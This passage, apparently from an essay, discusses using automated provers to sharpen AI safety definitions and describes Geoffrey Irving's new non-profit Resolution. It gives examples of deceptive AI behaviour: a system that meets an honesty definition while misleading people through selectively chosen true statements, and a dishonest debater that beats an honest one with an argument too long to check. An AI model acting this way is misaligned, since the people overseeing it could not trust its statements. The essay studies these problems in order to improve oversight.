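When proofs take little effort to produce, theorists have a new way to improve their definitions. Suppose a researcher proposes that an AI system is honest if it never asserts anything it considers false. An automated prover could show that a system that never answers meets this definition. It could also construct a system that meets the definition but misleads people by choosing which true statements to make. The researcher could then revise the definition and use the prover to derive its consequences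 again. A person would notice both problems unaided in this simple case, but similar problems in a complicated theory could take a person months to find.

This feedback loop can expose a definition that is empty, contradictory or too broad. But researchers still have to make and test a prediction to find out whether a trained network contains anything that matches the definition, as they did with the fractal in transformers. Now that proofs take less work, predictions should be easier to derive too, so theorists have less reason to put off testing their ideas.

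The Safeguarded AI programme has in effect acted on the inference about definitions. When AI progressed faster than expected, the programme's leaders stopped paying for specialised networks and spent more on languages for stating models and specifications. They did not try to accumulate theorems about AI.

Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, is taking a different approach to automated theory. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported the launch in June of Sequent, a non-profit since renamed Resolution. It combines researchers from the institute's alignment team with Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory to AI safety. Its founders hope to raise $100–150 million at first and expect to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. They will pursue several kinds of theory at once, along with experiments, because they expect many of the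 ideas to fail.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that theory may be easier to automate than experimental research because a machine can check a proof. AI models improve fastest on tasks with a clear test of success. Irving also thinks AI companies do hardly any theory, because experiments have worked so well for them. Their experiments are on systems weaker than the ones people worry about most, but a theorist can study a simplified model of a much more capable system and ask whether a method of supervising it would still work.

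Irving's main example is debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. The honest side is meant to win by pointing out the other side's mistakes. But a dishonest debater can offer an argument with so many steps that neither debater can find the flaw. The honest one can then say only that something is probably wrong, and the judge has no reason to agree. This problem can affect any method that relies on AI to explain its own conclusions, and nobody has a good solution.

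Experiments revealed this problem, which theorists can now describe mathematically. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, had people debate physics questions in front of a judge who did not know the answers. She found several tricks that won debates and changed the rules to prevent them, then found this one, which she could not prevent. Irving's example therefore shows what theory can do with a discovery and how a short cycle of experiments can supply one. An automated theorist that had never seen these debates might have proved many theorems that assume debaters can always find a flaw.

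Resolution's founders seem aware of this danger. They accept that their proofs will be about simplified settings and that an experiment could add confidence even after a formal proof. They hope to prove that, under stated assumptions, a training method becomes safe given enough time and data, and then to bring real training closer to those assumptions. They do not aim to prove guarantees for neural networks.

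They also want to use proofs and experiments as separate filters for ideas that AI produces. Suppose AI agents propose 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good. A filter that keeps all the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones will leave 109, of which about 9% are good. A second filter with the same error rate will leave about 20, of which half are good. This works only if the filters make different mistakes. If the theory and the experiment rely on the same false assumption about what a more capable system will be like, many bad ideas will pass both.

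A bigger difficulty is choosing what to prove. Resolution's founders write that finding good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI models do not yet have the judgement of the best researchers. In *TASTE*, most AI models did no better than chance at choosing between safety proposals, which also suggests that they lack this judgement. The founders plan to rely on experienced people for it while AI does much of the remaining work, but they are not confident that this will succeed in time.

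Irving also expects AI to become good at tasks without a clear test of success, and thinks superintelligence is most likely to arrive within two to three years. If so, AI may produce definitions as easily as proofs, which would remove the main remaining reason to begin theory early. People would still have to decide whether to accept a definition of honesty from an AI system whose honesty was in question. They couldn't use a proof checker to decide this, so they would need at least some understanding of their own before asking the system for a definition.
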